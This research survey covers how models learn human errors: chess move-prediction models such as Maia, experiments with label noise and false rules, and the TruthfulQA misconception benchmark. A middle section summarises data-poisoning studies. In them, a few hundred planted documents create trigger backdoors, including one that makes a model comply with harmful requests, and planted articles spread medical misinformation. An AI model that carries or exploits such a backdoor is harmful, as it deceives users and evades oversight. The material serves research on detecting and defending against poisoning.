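Anderson and colleagues also trained decision trees to predict whether an amateur would blunder, using equal numbers of blunders and other moves, so guessing would be right half the time. Features of the position gave 75% accuracy, the players' ratings 55% and the time left 53%. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not raise accuracy. Skill still mattered when players faced the same position. In 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders, rating alone gave 62% accuracy on average.

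Blunders therefore cluster in certain positions, and a model can learn from the board alone where to expect them. To copy a blunder, it also has to learn which wrong move people choose. This analysis can't show whether people choose the same one, because it recorded only whether they blundered, and the formula treats all the blunders in a position as equally likely to be chosen.

Stronger amateurs may share a mistake in a few common positions. Anderson and colleagues were surprised to find that they gave up a forced win in these positions more often than weaker amateurs did. One possible cause is a rule of thumb that players pick up as they improve and that fails in these positions. A model of stronger players could then inherit a mistake that a model of beginners would avoid.

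### How Maia predicts human moves

Most engines are poor models of human error because their designers built them to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes how researchers built Maia to predict what a player of a given strength would do:

1. They sorted Lichess games into nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and kept only games in which both players belonged to the same band.
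2. They took 12 million games from each band.
3. They trained a separate neural network on each set. The design came from AlphaZero, a program that had learned from games against itself. The input is the board and the last six moves by each side, and the output is a probability for every move.
4. To predict a move, they ran the network once and took the most probable move. They did not search through possible replies, as engines do.

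Maia does not use search, and adding even a small amount lowered its accuracy by five to ten percentage points. This is probably because a search finds the reply that punishes a bad capture and so rules out the capture, even though a person who overlooked that reply would have played it.

The researchers tested Maia on 10,000 new games from each band. They dropped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left. For comparison, they tested Stockfish at 15 search depths and eight versions of Leela, an open copy of AlphaZero, taken from different stages of its training. Stockfish matched 33–41% of the human moves, Leela at most 46%, and the Maia networks between 46% and 52.9%.

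Limiting Stockfish's search is the usual way to make it weak enough for amateurs to beat, but its mistakes still did not resemble human ones. Every version, even the weak ones, matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves. Each Maia network, by contrast, was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to the band it was trained on.

All the models predicted bad human moves less accurately than good ones, but almost every Maia network predicted blunders better than every version of Leela. This shows that Maia learned something about mistakes, although Leela is a weak baseline because a strong engine seldom blunders.

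The researchers trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, but not which one. They trained it on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. On a test with equal numbers of each, it was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board and 71.7% when also given details such as the players' ratings and clock times. Like the tablebase results, this shows that people's blunders are partly predictable, but not that a model would play the same ones.

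Some of what Maia learns is common to players of very different strength. Any two Maia networks that the researchers compared chose the same move in at least 65% of positions. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in 10,000 positions where Maia and Leela recommended different moves. Maia captured, gave check and castled more often than Leela, as one would expect from a model of people. It did not avoid retreats, although people tend to overlook them. These tendencies are not necessarily errors, but a tendency to capture becomes an inherited flaw whenever the capture loses.

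### Models of one person

A Maia network predicts what players of one rating tend to do, so it blurs together their personal habits. To model individuals, McIlroy-Young and colleagues started each player's model from the Maia network for the 1900 rating band. The choice of starting band made little difference, although they had expected the player's own band to work better. They then trained all layers of the network further on 80% of the player's games and tested it on games they had held back, again excluding each side's first five moves.

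| Games by the player | Nearest Maia network | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The average gain was four to five percentage points, but early attempts to model grandmasters did not match it. The researchers suspect that grandmasters' moves are so close to the best ones that ordinary engines already predict them well.

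A gain of this size is enough to identify a player among 400 from 100 games, but much of that success came from openings. Accuracy fell from 98% with whole games to 95% without each side's first five moves and 55% without the first 15. With only ten games and the first 15 moves removed, accuracy was 11%, compared with 0.25% for guessing, so moves after the opening also help identify the player. Part of the fall occurs because later cut-offs leave fewer moves to compare.

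McIlroy-Young and colleagues do not mention excluding opening moves from the test that identified players from their blunders alone, so part of its 98.9% success rate may come from dubious opening moves that a player repeats across games. Such moves are habitual mistakes, but a model can memorise them without learning anything about how the player thinks in a new position.

The test also counted roughly 35% of all moves as blunders, which is surprisingly high. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, used Stockfish to grade 100,000 moves from fast Lichess games and found that about a fifth lost the equivalent of a pawn or more. The blunder test had a stricter threshold, about 1.7 pawns from a level position, so it should have caught fewer moves. The players and engine settings differed, but if the test counted many ordinary moves as blunders, the 98.9% figure is weaker evidence about mistakes than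 it seems.

A comparison that excludes the first five moves is better evidence. The personal models predicted moves of every quality, from the best to serious blunders, more accurately than the Maia networks did. For large mistakes, they generally gave the player's actual move a higher probability than the 1900 network did. Each personal model started as a copy of that network and then learned from the player's games, so the increase must come from those games. The player's good moves also became more probable, so the model learned errors and style together.

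Newer methods need much less data. According to *Matilda* (2026), a system called Maia4All can predict an individual's moves from about 20 games by starting from a description of similar players. A person will seldom make the same mistake twice outside the opening in 20 games, so such a model probably has to take most of its mistakes from the similar players.

### Habits and slips

The model in *Otter*, published in August 2026, predicts fewer blunders than players make, which makes it harder to claim that such models simply inherit blunders. *Otter* attributes this partly to training the model to predict the most common move at each skill level, and calls it a limitation of all earlier human chess models. The paper doesn't measure the size of the shortfall.

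A program that always picks its most probable move can still reproduce a habit like the club player's capture of the loose pawn, even if the player makes that move less than half the time. Suppose he took the pawn 40% of the time and played each of three sound moves 20% of the time. The capture would still be the most probable move, so the program would take the pawn every time.

A program that always picks the most probable move also never reproduces a player's rare slips. Suppose that in ordinary positions the player makes the obvious move 95% of the time and otherwise leaves a piece undefended, in one of five equally likely ways. He will slip twice in a 40-move game, on average. The program will never slip, because an accurate model gives each slip a probability of only 1%.

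The slips return when the program samples its moves. At a temperature of 1, it slips twice a game, as the player does, and at 0.5 about once in 45 games.

Even at a temperature of 1, the program matches how often the player makes mistakes, but not which mistakes he makes. If he leaves a rook undefended on move 23, the program will do the same in that position only once in 100 tries. Sampling can therefore make a program play at a realistic strength without improving its predictions of where a person will go wrong.

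Some apparent slips become more predictable when the model has more information. With only the board and the players' ratings, a version of Otter correctly predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves of the game raised this to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. These gains cover all moves, so they don't show how many of the newly predicted moves were mistakes.

Johnson used ChessMimic to study the effect of time pressure more closely. ChessMimic has a separate move model for each of 14 rating bands, and each model takes the player's remaining time as an input. Johnson first found that people lost two pawns' worth or more on 8.5% of moves made with over two minutes left and on 15% of those made with under five seconds. He then changed only the clock in the model's input for a set of positions, from 120 seconds to one second.

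The model's first choice changed in only 16–21% of positions. The average probability of the first-choice move fell from 55% to 47%, and the difference went to worse moves. Weighted by the model's probabilities, the average loss per move rose from 0.88 to 1.16 pawns. The model had learned that people play worse when short of time, but it reflected this mostly by spreading probability across more possible errors. A program that always played the model's first choice would show much less of this effect, but the public version of ChessMimic samples its moves.

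We can't tell from these results whether ChessMimic blunders as often as people do, because Johnson measured the people and the model on different samples and capped the losses only for the model. A direct test would add up the probability a model gives to all blundering moves in each position, then compare the average with how often people blundered in those positions. That would show whether the model gives blunders too little probability or whether they are lost only when the program picks the most probable move.

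The choice of loss may affect how well a model reproduces rare mistakes. ChessMimic uses the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Like cross-entropy, this loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the data, but it penalises errors about rare moves much less. Suppose players make a certain slip 1% of the time and a model assigns it a probability of only 0.1%, with the missing probability going to the usual move. This adds about 0.014 to the average cross-entropy but only 0.00016 to the average squared loss.

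### Newer models

The Maia project has since produced two more general models. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that covers all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then introduced Maia-3, which represents each of the 64 squares separately. On a shared test of 884,049 positions from fast games, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the players' moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, a model that also used search.

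Johnson compared ChessMimic with both newer models on about 4.8 million positions from games played in April 2026. The Maia-3 figures below are for its largest version.

| Player's rating | Maia-2 | ChessMimic | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

Otter's 55.2% doesn't belong in this table because its test used slower games, drew equal numbers of positions from each rating band, and included opening moves that the other tests left out.

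Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model predicts mistakes. If one move in ten is a blunder, a model could match 90% of moves without ever predicting a blunder. The five-point improvement from Maia-2 to Maia-3 could come entirely from better predictions of good moves.

ChessMimic's results on tactical puzzles are more informative. Johnson trained one move model from scratch on games by players rated 1800–1900, then trained 13 copies of it further, each on games from a different rating band. He tested all 14 models on 74,424 puzzles, each with a single correct move, and counted only the model's first choice. As inputs, he used a rating from the middle of each model's band and a comfortable two minutes on the clock.

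The original model solved 72.1% of the puzzles. The copy trained on players rated below 1000 solved 52.6%, and the copy trained on players rated 2200 and above solved 76.5%. All the copies started from the same network, so training on weaker players' games appears to have made the model worse at tactics. The test used only each model's first-choice move, so these failures can't be random slips from sampling.

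One of the largest gaps was in puzzles where the player has to delay an expected move, such as a recapture, to make a stronger threat first. The model for players rated below 1000 solved 29.7% of these, and the model for the highest rating band solved 63.2%. A beginner's habit of recapturing at once would explain the gap.

Johnson gives another possible explanation for the weakest model's low score. Difficult tactical positions seldom come up in beginners' games, so the model may be failing on unfamiliar positions rather than copying players' mistakes. The model for players rated 1000–1100 solved 65.3%, nearly 13 points more than the one for players below 1000, a large jump for neighbouring bands. Comparing the models' wrong answers with the moves beginners choose in the same puzzles would help separate the two explanations.

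## False rules in controlled training, and how many bad examples it takes

Researchers who train a model on human games can't choose the players' mistakes, so it is often unclear whether the model copied an error or made one of its own. Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers write the errors themselves, decide how often each one appears, and can train another model on the same material without the errors.

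The basic experiment trains a model on both right and wrong answers to the same question. If the model only copies frequencies, the right answer's probability will equal its share of the data. A higher probability would mean that training itself somewhat favours right answers.

### Random labels

The early experiments used images. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to classify images. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels.

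Researchers added up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The best network still recognised 91% of new digits. It helps explain this result that a random label is right one time in ten by chance. Out of every 101 labels for a given digit, about 11 were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared about 10 times, so the right label was still the most common by about one percentage point.

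Networks tolerated less label noise on harder images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a large network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, a network's top five guesses included the right label 70% of the time with five random labels for each correct one.

Random labels spread errors evenly across the wrong digits, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise with more structure. They used 20 noisy labels for each clean one and gradually concentrated the wrong labels on particular digits, from all wrong digits being equally common to the most common wrong digit being as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under purely random noise until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. It made little difference whether that wrong digit looked like the right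 one.

The majority vote among sources would predict this, but a network needs enough data to detect a narrow majority. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten noisy labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Removing correct examples lowered accuracy more than adding wrong ones did.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved a limit for errors that are spread evenly. Suppose there are K classes, and a label is wrong with probability p. The right label then has probability 1 − p and each wrong one has p/(K − 1), so the right one is the most common as long as

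p < (K − 1)/K

With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong, and the MNIST experiment came close to this limit at about 89%. Priebe and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, certain deep networks reach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below the limit, without treating the noise specially.

Neither result covers errors that depend on the individual image. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong label depend on the digit but not on the handwriting. Human labelers are more likely to mislabel the same few examples. If most of them read a carelessly closed 4 as a 9, a network will probably learn to misread those 4s too, even if it scores well overall.

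### One false rule against many errors

Classifiers usually output only their top answer. A language model may sample from all its probabilities, so the probability it gives to wrong answers also matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured that probability with mathematical problems that appear in the training text once with a right solution and once with a wrong one.

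For each training set, a program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each solution was a short series of written steps. Krestnikov then trained small language models from scratch on these texts alone, so the models couldn't have learned the right answers elsewhere.

One of the problems asks for 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x, which simplifies to 2x + 15. The wrong solutions came in two versions:

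- With random errors, one step of the solution contains a plausible slip. It might end in 2x + 11, and the next problem would go wrong in some unrelated way.
- With a coherent false rule, the solutions might always multiply only the first term in the bracket, so that 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

Right and wrong solutions are equally common in both versions. The versions differ only in whether a model could work out the wrong answer from the problem.

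Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that falls on the right solution:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …)

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written for that problem, an average of 12 in the random version. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%, however many kinds of error there are.

Earlier studies usually compared the right answer with just one wrong answer, which makes the preference for truth look larger than it is. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are right but can't predict which of ten possible slips a wrong one will contain. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each slip 5%. Compared with only the slip that was in the training text, the right answer has 50/(50 + 5), or 91%, of the combined probability, and it is the more probable answer in every such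 comparison. When all ten slips are counted, its share is 50/(50 + 50), or 50%, so the model has no preference for truth. A coherent false rule produces only one wrong answer to each problem, so the two methods agree.

The table shows the average share of probability on the right solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors, one wrong answer counted | Random errors, all wrong answers counted | Coherent false rule |
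|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, a model with 86 million parameters gives the right solution nine points more weight than its frequency in the training data. Counting only one wrong answer would have made this effect look three times as large, at 27.6 points. When the errors follow a coherent false rule, models show no preference for the truth at any size.

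The smallest models have low numbers because they are so poor at arithmetic that they give probability to many answers that were never in the data, not because they favour random errors over the truth. Krestnikov checked this by training models on only correct solutions to a related set of problems. By the same method of counting, the correct solution got 99.7% of the probability at 86 million parameters but only 64.1% at 3.5 million. The smaller models could therefore have a small preference for truth that the results don't show.

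The figures for the coherent rule are slightly below 50% because its wrong solutions are slightly shorter on average, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. The largest model's share is 48.8% across all problems and 49.3% among those whose right and wrong solutions have the same length.

A separate training set, where each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong answer, gave almost the same result at the largest size, with 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a coherent rule. With this set, the preference for truth already appeared at 12 million parameters. The contrast is therefore fairly well supported at 86 million parameters, but the size at which it begins depends on the data.

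Krestnikov also tried more than one random error per problem. With four wrong solutions for each right one, the right solution would get 20% if the model only copied frequencies, but it got 36.1%. The preference for right solutions does not seem to shrink as random errors become more common, although this test used only two training runs for each setting.

The two kinds of error differ more in practice than the modest nine-point preference suggests. When the largest models wrote out their most probable solution to 500 test problems, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% and those trained with a coherent rule solved 35.5%. Random errors split the wrong half of the probability among many different slips, so the right answer is often still the most probable one, even if the model doesn't favor correct answers overall. Neither kind of training produced a model that could do the multi-step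 arithmetic.

Coherent errors had the same effect in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and consistently swapped the names in half of the training text, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models assigned a higher probability to the true version than to the swapped one in only 46–49% of pairs. When the swaps were random, there were too many possible false versions to count, so Krestnikov drew no conclusion about them.

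### Errors that a model can predict

A single false rule produces fewer distinct wrong answers than random slips do, and its wrong answers are predictable. To separate the effects of these two differences, Krestnikov kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed only how each wrong answer in the training text was selected from that set.

In the easiest version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which. A model could learn this by matching each digit to an amount. In harder versions, the amount depended on the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest, it depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned the rule. Krestnikov scored these versions and the random one against the same list of about 17 or 18 wrong answers, using problems the models hadn't seen in training.

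These models were larger, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and followed the design of Qwen3, a family of open language models. The table gives the right solution's share at 474 million parameters. In the last row, each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

| What determined the wrong answer | Share on the right solution |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
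| Three last digits | 48.8% |
| Two last digits | 49.2% |
| One last digit | 43.4% |
| A single false rule | 49.9% |

The correct solution did best when the model couldn't predict the error and worst when the error was easiest to predict. Random errors, errors that depended on one last digit, and errors that followed a single rule each gave similar results at all five model sizes.

The models had learned the digit rule only in part, so it would be easy to read too much into the 43.4%. Compared only with the wrong answer that the digit pointed to, the right answer still had 65% of the probability. Very roughly, then, the right answer had 43% of the total probability, that wrong answer had a little under a quarter, and other errors had the remaining third.

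The low share might mean that the models had moved towards the false answers, or just that they were less sure of the right one. Krestnikov saved only the ratios and deleted the models, so no one can tell which from the data. The random and digit-based versions also used different sets of problems, so the comparison is less exact.

Another experiment doesn't fit this pattern. Its false rule always added the same amount to the first multiplication and did the remaining steps correctly. The rule is consistent and gives only one wrong answer of matching length, yet the right solution got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no measured explanation. This rule may be harder to follow than the correct method, because a model has to multiply correctly and then add something, whereas multiplying only the first term in a bracket saves work. That would also explain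 why the gap is smaller in the larger model. If so, a false rule escapes correction only when it is about as easy to learn as the true one.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

An earlier version of the work made the stronger claim that a model should favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it. Correct mathematics can be described with a few rules, while random errors must be described separately for each problem. On this view, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly training should push a model away from it.

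The main evidence came from assigning several false rules to problems at random. With one false rule, the models gave the correct solution a higher probability in 47% of pairs. With two, the figure rose to 79%, which seemed to show that even a little extra complexity made the models less likely to favor false solutions.

The jump came from comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time. When Krestnikov counted both wrong answers, the right solution's share was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The second rule had only split the wrong answers' probability in half. Another experiment varied how many fixed amounts a false rule had to store, from one to 64. At 86 million parameters, the right solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared with one wrong answer, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all of them.

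Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly training rejects it. He also withdrew two smaller claims. One was that coherent errors do better than the truth, a result caused by their shorter length. The other was that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The title still mentions compression, but the current version presents it only as the motivation for the experiments.

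These corrections make the remaining results more credible, but they still need independent confirmation. The work is a preprint by one author, its largest model is tiny by current standards, and nearly all of the evidence comes from artificial mathematics. The preference for truth may also depend on the type of network. A 413-million-parameter model in the older GPT-2 design gave the right solution 51.2%, barely above the level expected from copying frequencies, while a Qwen3-style model of about the same size gave it 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

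### When the false rule is more common

In the experiments described so far, correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, or the incorrect ones were random. Krestnikov also made a coherent false rule more common than the correct one and counted how often a model gave the false solution a higher probability.

| Right and wrong solutions in the training text | Pairs in which the false solution was rated higher |
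|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 52.8% |
| 40% and 60% | 72.2% |
| 30% and 70% | 85.3% |
| 20% and 80% | 90.4% |

Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. However, these results come from the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters, and they don't show how large the difference in probability was. A model that copied frequencies perfectly would assign the false solution a higher probability in every pair once false solutions were in the majority. The gradual rise probably reflects the small model's imprecise learning.

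Models might favor the truth again if the false rule leads to contradictions elsewhere. In one variation, Krestnikov added steps that checked answers against another kind of problem. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the 86-million-parameter models rated the right solution higher in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. He didn't measure the full share of probability for this version, so the improvement could be another effect of counting only one wrong answer.

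### How few documents are enough

In these experiments, usually at least half of the training text on each topic was wrong. Researchers have also studied data poisoning, in which someone adds documents to a model's training data to change its behaviour, to find out how few such documents are enough. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

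Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size normally received about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

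The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random places in the training data to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They measured success by comparing how unpredictable the models' text was with and without the trigger.

The backdoor didn't work with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also developed at about the same stage of training in all the models, after they had seen a similar number of planted documents.

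Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The proportion of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on their number. They then trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, further on chosen examples, some of which taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

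These backdoors may not last. In the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the planted examples. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive post-training, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. They also leave open whether more complicated behaviours would need more examples.

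### Medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues planted false information that did not depend on a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of their study, describes a simulated attack on a popular training dataset. The dataset, The Pile, is a large public collection of text that includes medical research.

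According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The increase would be more serious if this figure means percentage points rather than a proportion of the earlier rate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, adds that the increase was in responses to adversarial prompts, so the figure doesn't show how often an ordinary patient's question would get a harmful answer.

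TechSpot reports that over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning. A model trained without the planted articles also gets some medical questions wrong, so the increase over that model's error rate is better evidence of the articles' effect than the 7% figure alone.

The poisoned models did as well as before on standard tests, and the review article cites this as evidence that such tests fail to detect poisoning. A test can reveal a false belief only if its questions cover it, and a general test may contain few or no questions about the planted claims.

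The team had more success with a separate check, which worked because it compared the model's answers with an external standard, a database of established medical relationships. The review article reports that the check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

### Triggers and ordinary false beliefs

A trigger and an ordinary false claim meet different amounts of conflicting text in the training data, so the two studies together don't show that 250 documents could teach any model any false claim.

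Clean text hardly ever contains a trigger phrase, so the planted behaviour follows almost every time the model sees the phrase in training. Adding more clean text does not change this, because it provides almost no examples of anything else following the phrase. The model only needs enough planted examples to learn the connection. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which would offset any dilution by clean text.

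An ordinary false claim competes with text that gives the right answer. Suppose 250 documents make a false claim about a medicine and 10,000 state the truth. The false documents make up about 2.4% of the total. If the number of true documents grows twentyfold to 200,000 while the number of false ones stays the same, their share falls to about 0.12%. A model that copies these frequencies would seldom repeat the claim in either case, and one that always gives its most probable answer never would.

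For an obscure medicine with only 100 correct documents, the same 250 false ones would make up 71% of the relevant text. The false claim would probably become the model's usual answer. The best protection is more correct text about that medicine, since text about other subjects doesn't contradict the claim.

Vaccines are a well-covered subject, so the planted articles in the medical study were probably a minority of the text about them. But they must have been a much larger share of that text than of the whole dataset. For example, if 0.1% of the dataset had been about vaccines, the planted million tokens would have been about 1% of the vaccine text. A modest increase in harmful answers is roughly what one would expect if the model sometimes repeats a minority view.

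TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the planted articles hadn't covered, so the number of bad documents on a subject doesn't fully explain a model's errors on it. The models may have learned a general style of unreliable medical writing along with the particular claims.

The two studies also suggest different ways to extrapolate to larger models. TechSpot quotes the medical team's estimate that an attack on a version of LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so the estimate assumes that the percentage of false text matters. Souly and colleagues found that this percentage hardly mattered for triggers. For an ordinary false belief, the share of text on that subject that is false is more likely to matter, but neither study varied this directly.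 A clearer test would be to plant a fixed number of false articles on one subject and vary the number of correct articles on it in the training data.

Training data can also contain accidental mistakes that nothing in it contradicts. Suppose an encyclopaedia gives the wrong founding date for a small town, and 250 websites copy it. If no other page mentions the date, the model has no correct examples to learn from, and adding more text won't help unless it includes the right date. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to teach a model their gibberish trigger, but teaching it a wrong date may take more or fewer.

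## Common misconceptions in language models

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and many have said so online. When researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the model's training text.

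"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" distinguishes imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that models learn from their training data, from mistakes in arithmetic. GPT-3 answered 14,812 when asked for 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643. Hardly anyone can have written that wrong answer, so the model had failed to learn multiplication. Wrong guesses about rare facts, such as a stranger's birthday, aren't imitative falsehoods either.

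A model that predicts its training text more accurately should get more multiplications right, but it should also repeat common myths more often.

A claim can be common in text without being widely believed. People who don't think black cats bring bad luck have little reason to write about it. Some of a model's false answers come from fiction. GPT-3 gave flying as a use for broomsticks, though few of the people who wrote its training text can have believed that.

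### The benchmark

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, proverbs and conspiracies. They started with questions that some people would answer wrongly, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model first.

Each model generated free-form answers at a temperature of zero. The researchers graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They judged by literal truth, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counted as false. An answer was truthful if it asserted nothing false. Because "I have no comment" met that standard, the researchers separately graded whether each answer was informative.

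For a human baseline, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and about two minutes for each, and 94% of the answers were graded as true. GPT-3's best result was 58%, with a prompt describing a professor who avoids common myths and says "no comment" unless he is certain. With the standard prompt, 20% of its answers were true. Most of the gain came from declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%.

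The finding that larger models did worse attracted the most attention. The last column of this table shows the third column of figures divided by the second.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
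| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Much of the decline in truthfulness happened because larger models gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror. Among informative answers, the share that was true hardly changed with model size.

A multiple-choice version of the test gives better evidence of a real decline, because a model can't give a noncommittal answer. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to true and false answers. The largest model in GPT-Neo/J, an open family similar to GPT-3, scored 12% lower than the smallest.

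Dropping the questions that the largest GPT-3 got right also made that model look worse. On the 380 questions that were not screened this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored lowest, at 0.26.

### Did the errors come from imitation?

A model might fail these questions because their wording is odd. To check this, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. GPT-3 said that fortune cookies came from China, which is false, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. It said that people can turn into pillars of salt but not into trees. On these control questions, larger models did better than smaller ones in every family.

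The researchers also reworded the original questions without changing their meaning. Scores stayed about the same, and the model often repeated the same myth. For example, both wordings of one question produced the answer that a goldfish has a three-second memory.

The GPT-Neo/J models showed a similar decline in truthfulness with size, although the questions had not been chosen to make them fail. Their training text resembled GPT-3's, so they should have learned many of the same misconceptions.

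Together, these checks make it unlikely that odd wording explains the false answers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other weaknesses that depend on a question's meaning. They also didn't count how often each myth occurs in the training text, or retrain a model without the myths. Imitation is still the best explanation for most of the false answers, especially since models in other experiments learned false claims that researchers had planted in their training text.

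### How newer models do

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Models released soon afterwards did better, although still worse than the human baseline. Anthropic gave one of its models extra training to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest answers. At the largest sizes, its multiple-choice scores rose with size again. Without the extra training, larger versions did worse, as with GPT-3.

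In January 2025, the benchmark's creators published a new version with two options per question, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025). The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human accuracy, though they had no human score for the new version. Larger models no longer seemed to do worse than smaller ones, even with pretraining alone, but Evans, Chua and Lin were unsure whether this also held when models answered in their own words.

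They don't say why the trend reversed in pretrained models, but cleaner text may have helped. The developers of Gopher, an early successor to GPT-3, had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources.

More recent results suggest that the best models answer most direct questions about misconceptions correctly. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions on misconceptions about medical scanners. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nine, and the older Llama 3.3 answered eight. Every model except Opus missed the same question. They may have learned the same myth from their training text, or the question may have been difficult or badly written. Ten questions are also too few to compare the models.

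Misconceptions cause more trouble when they are built into a question. *MedRedFlag* (2026) tested models on real health questions that contained false assumptions. GPT-5 addressed the assumption in 88% of cases but still went along with it in 73%. If both percentages cover the same set of answers, at least 61% of the answers did both. For example, a model might tell a patient that antibiotics don't work on colds and then suggest a dose. Asking the model only whether antibiotics cure colds would not reveal this problem.

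### Shortcuts, leaked questions and disputed answers

A high score on TruthfulQA doesn't necessarily mean that a model has unlearned the myths. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options were often paraphrases of each other. If three options are versions of "you will have bad luck" and the fourth is "nothing will happen", the fourth is probably right. In the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question.

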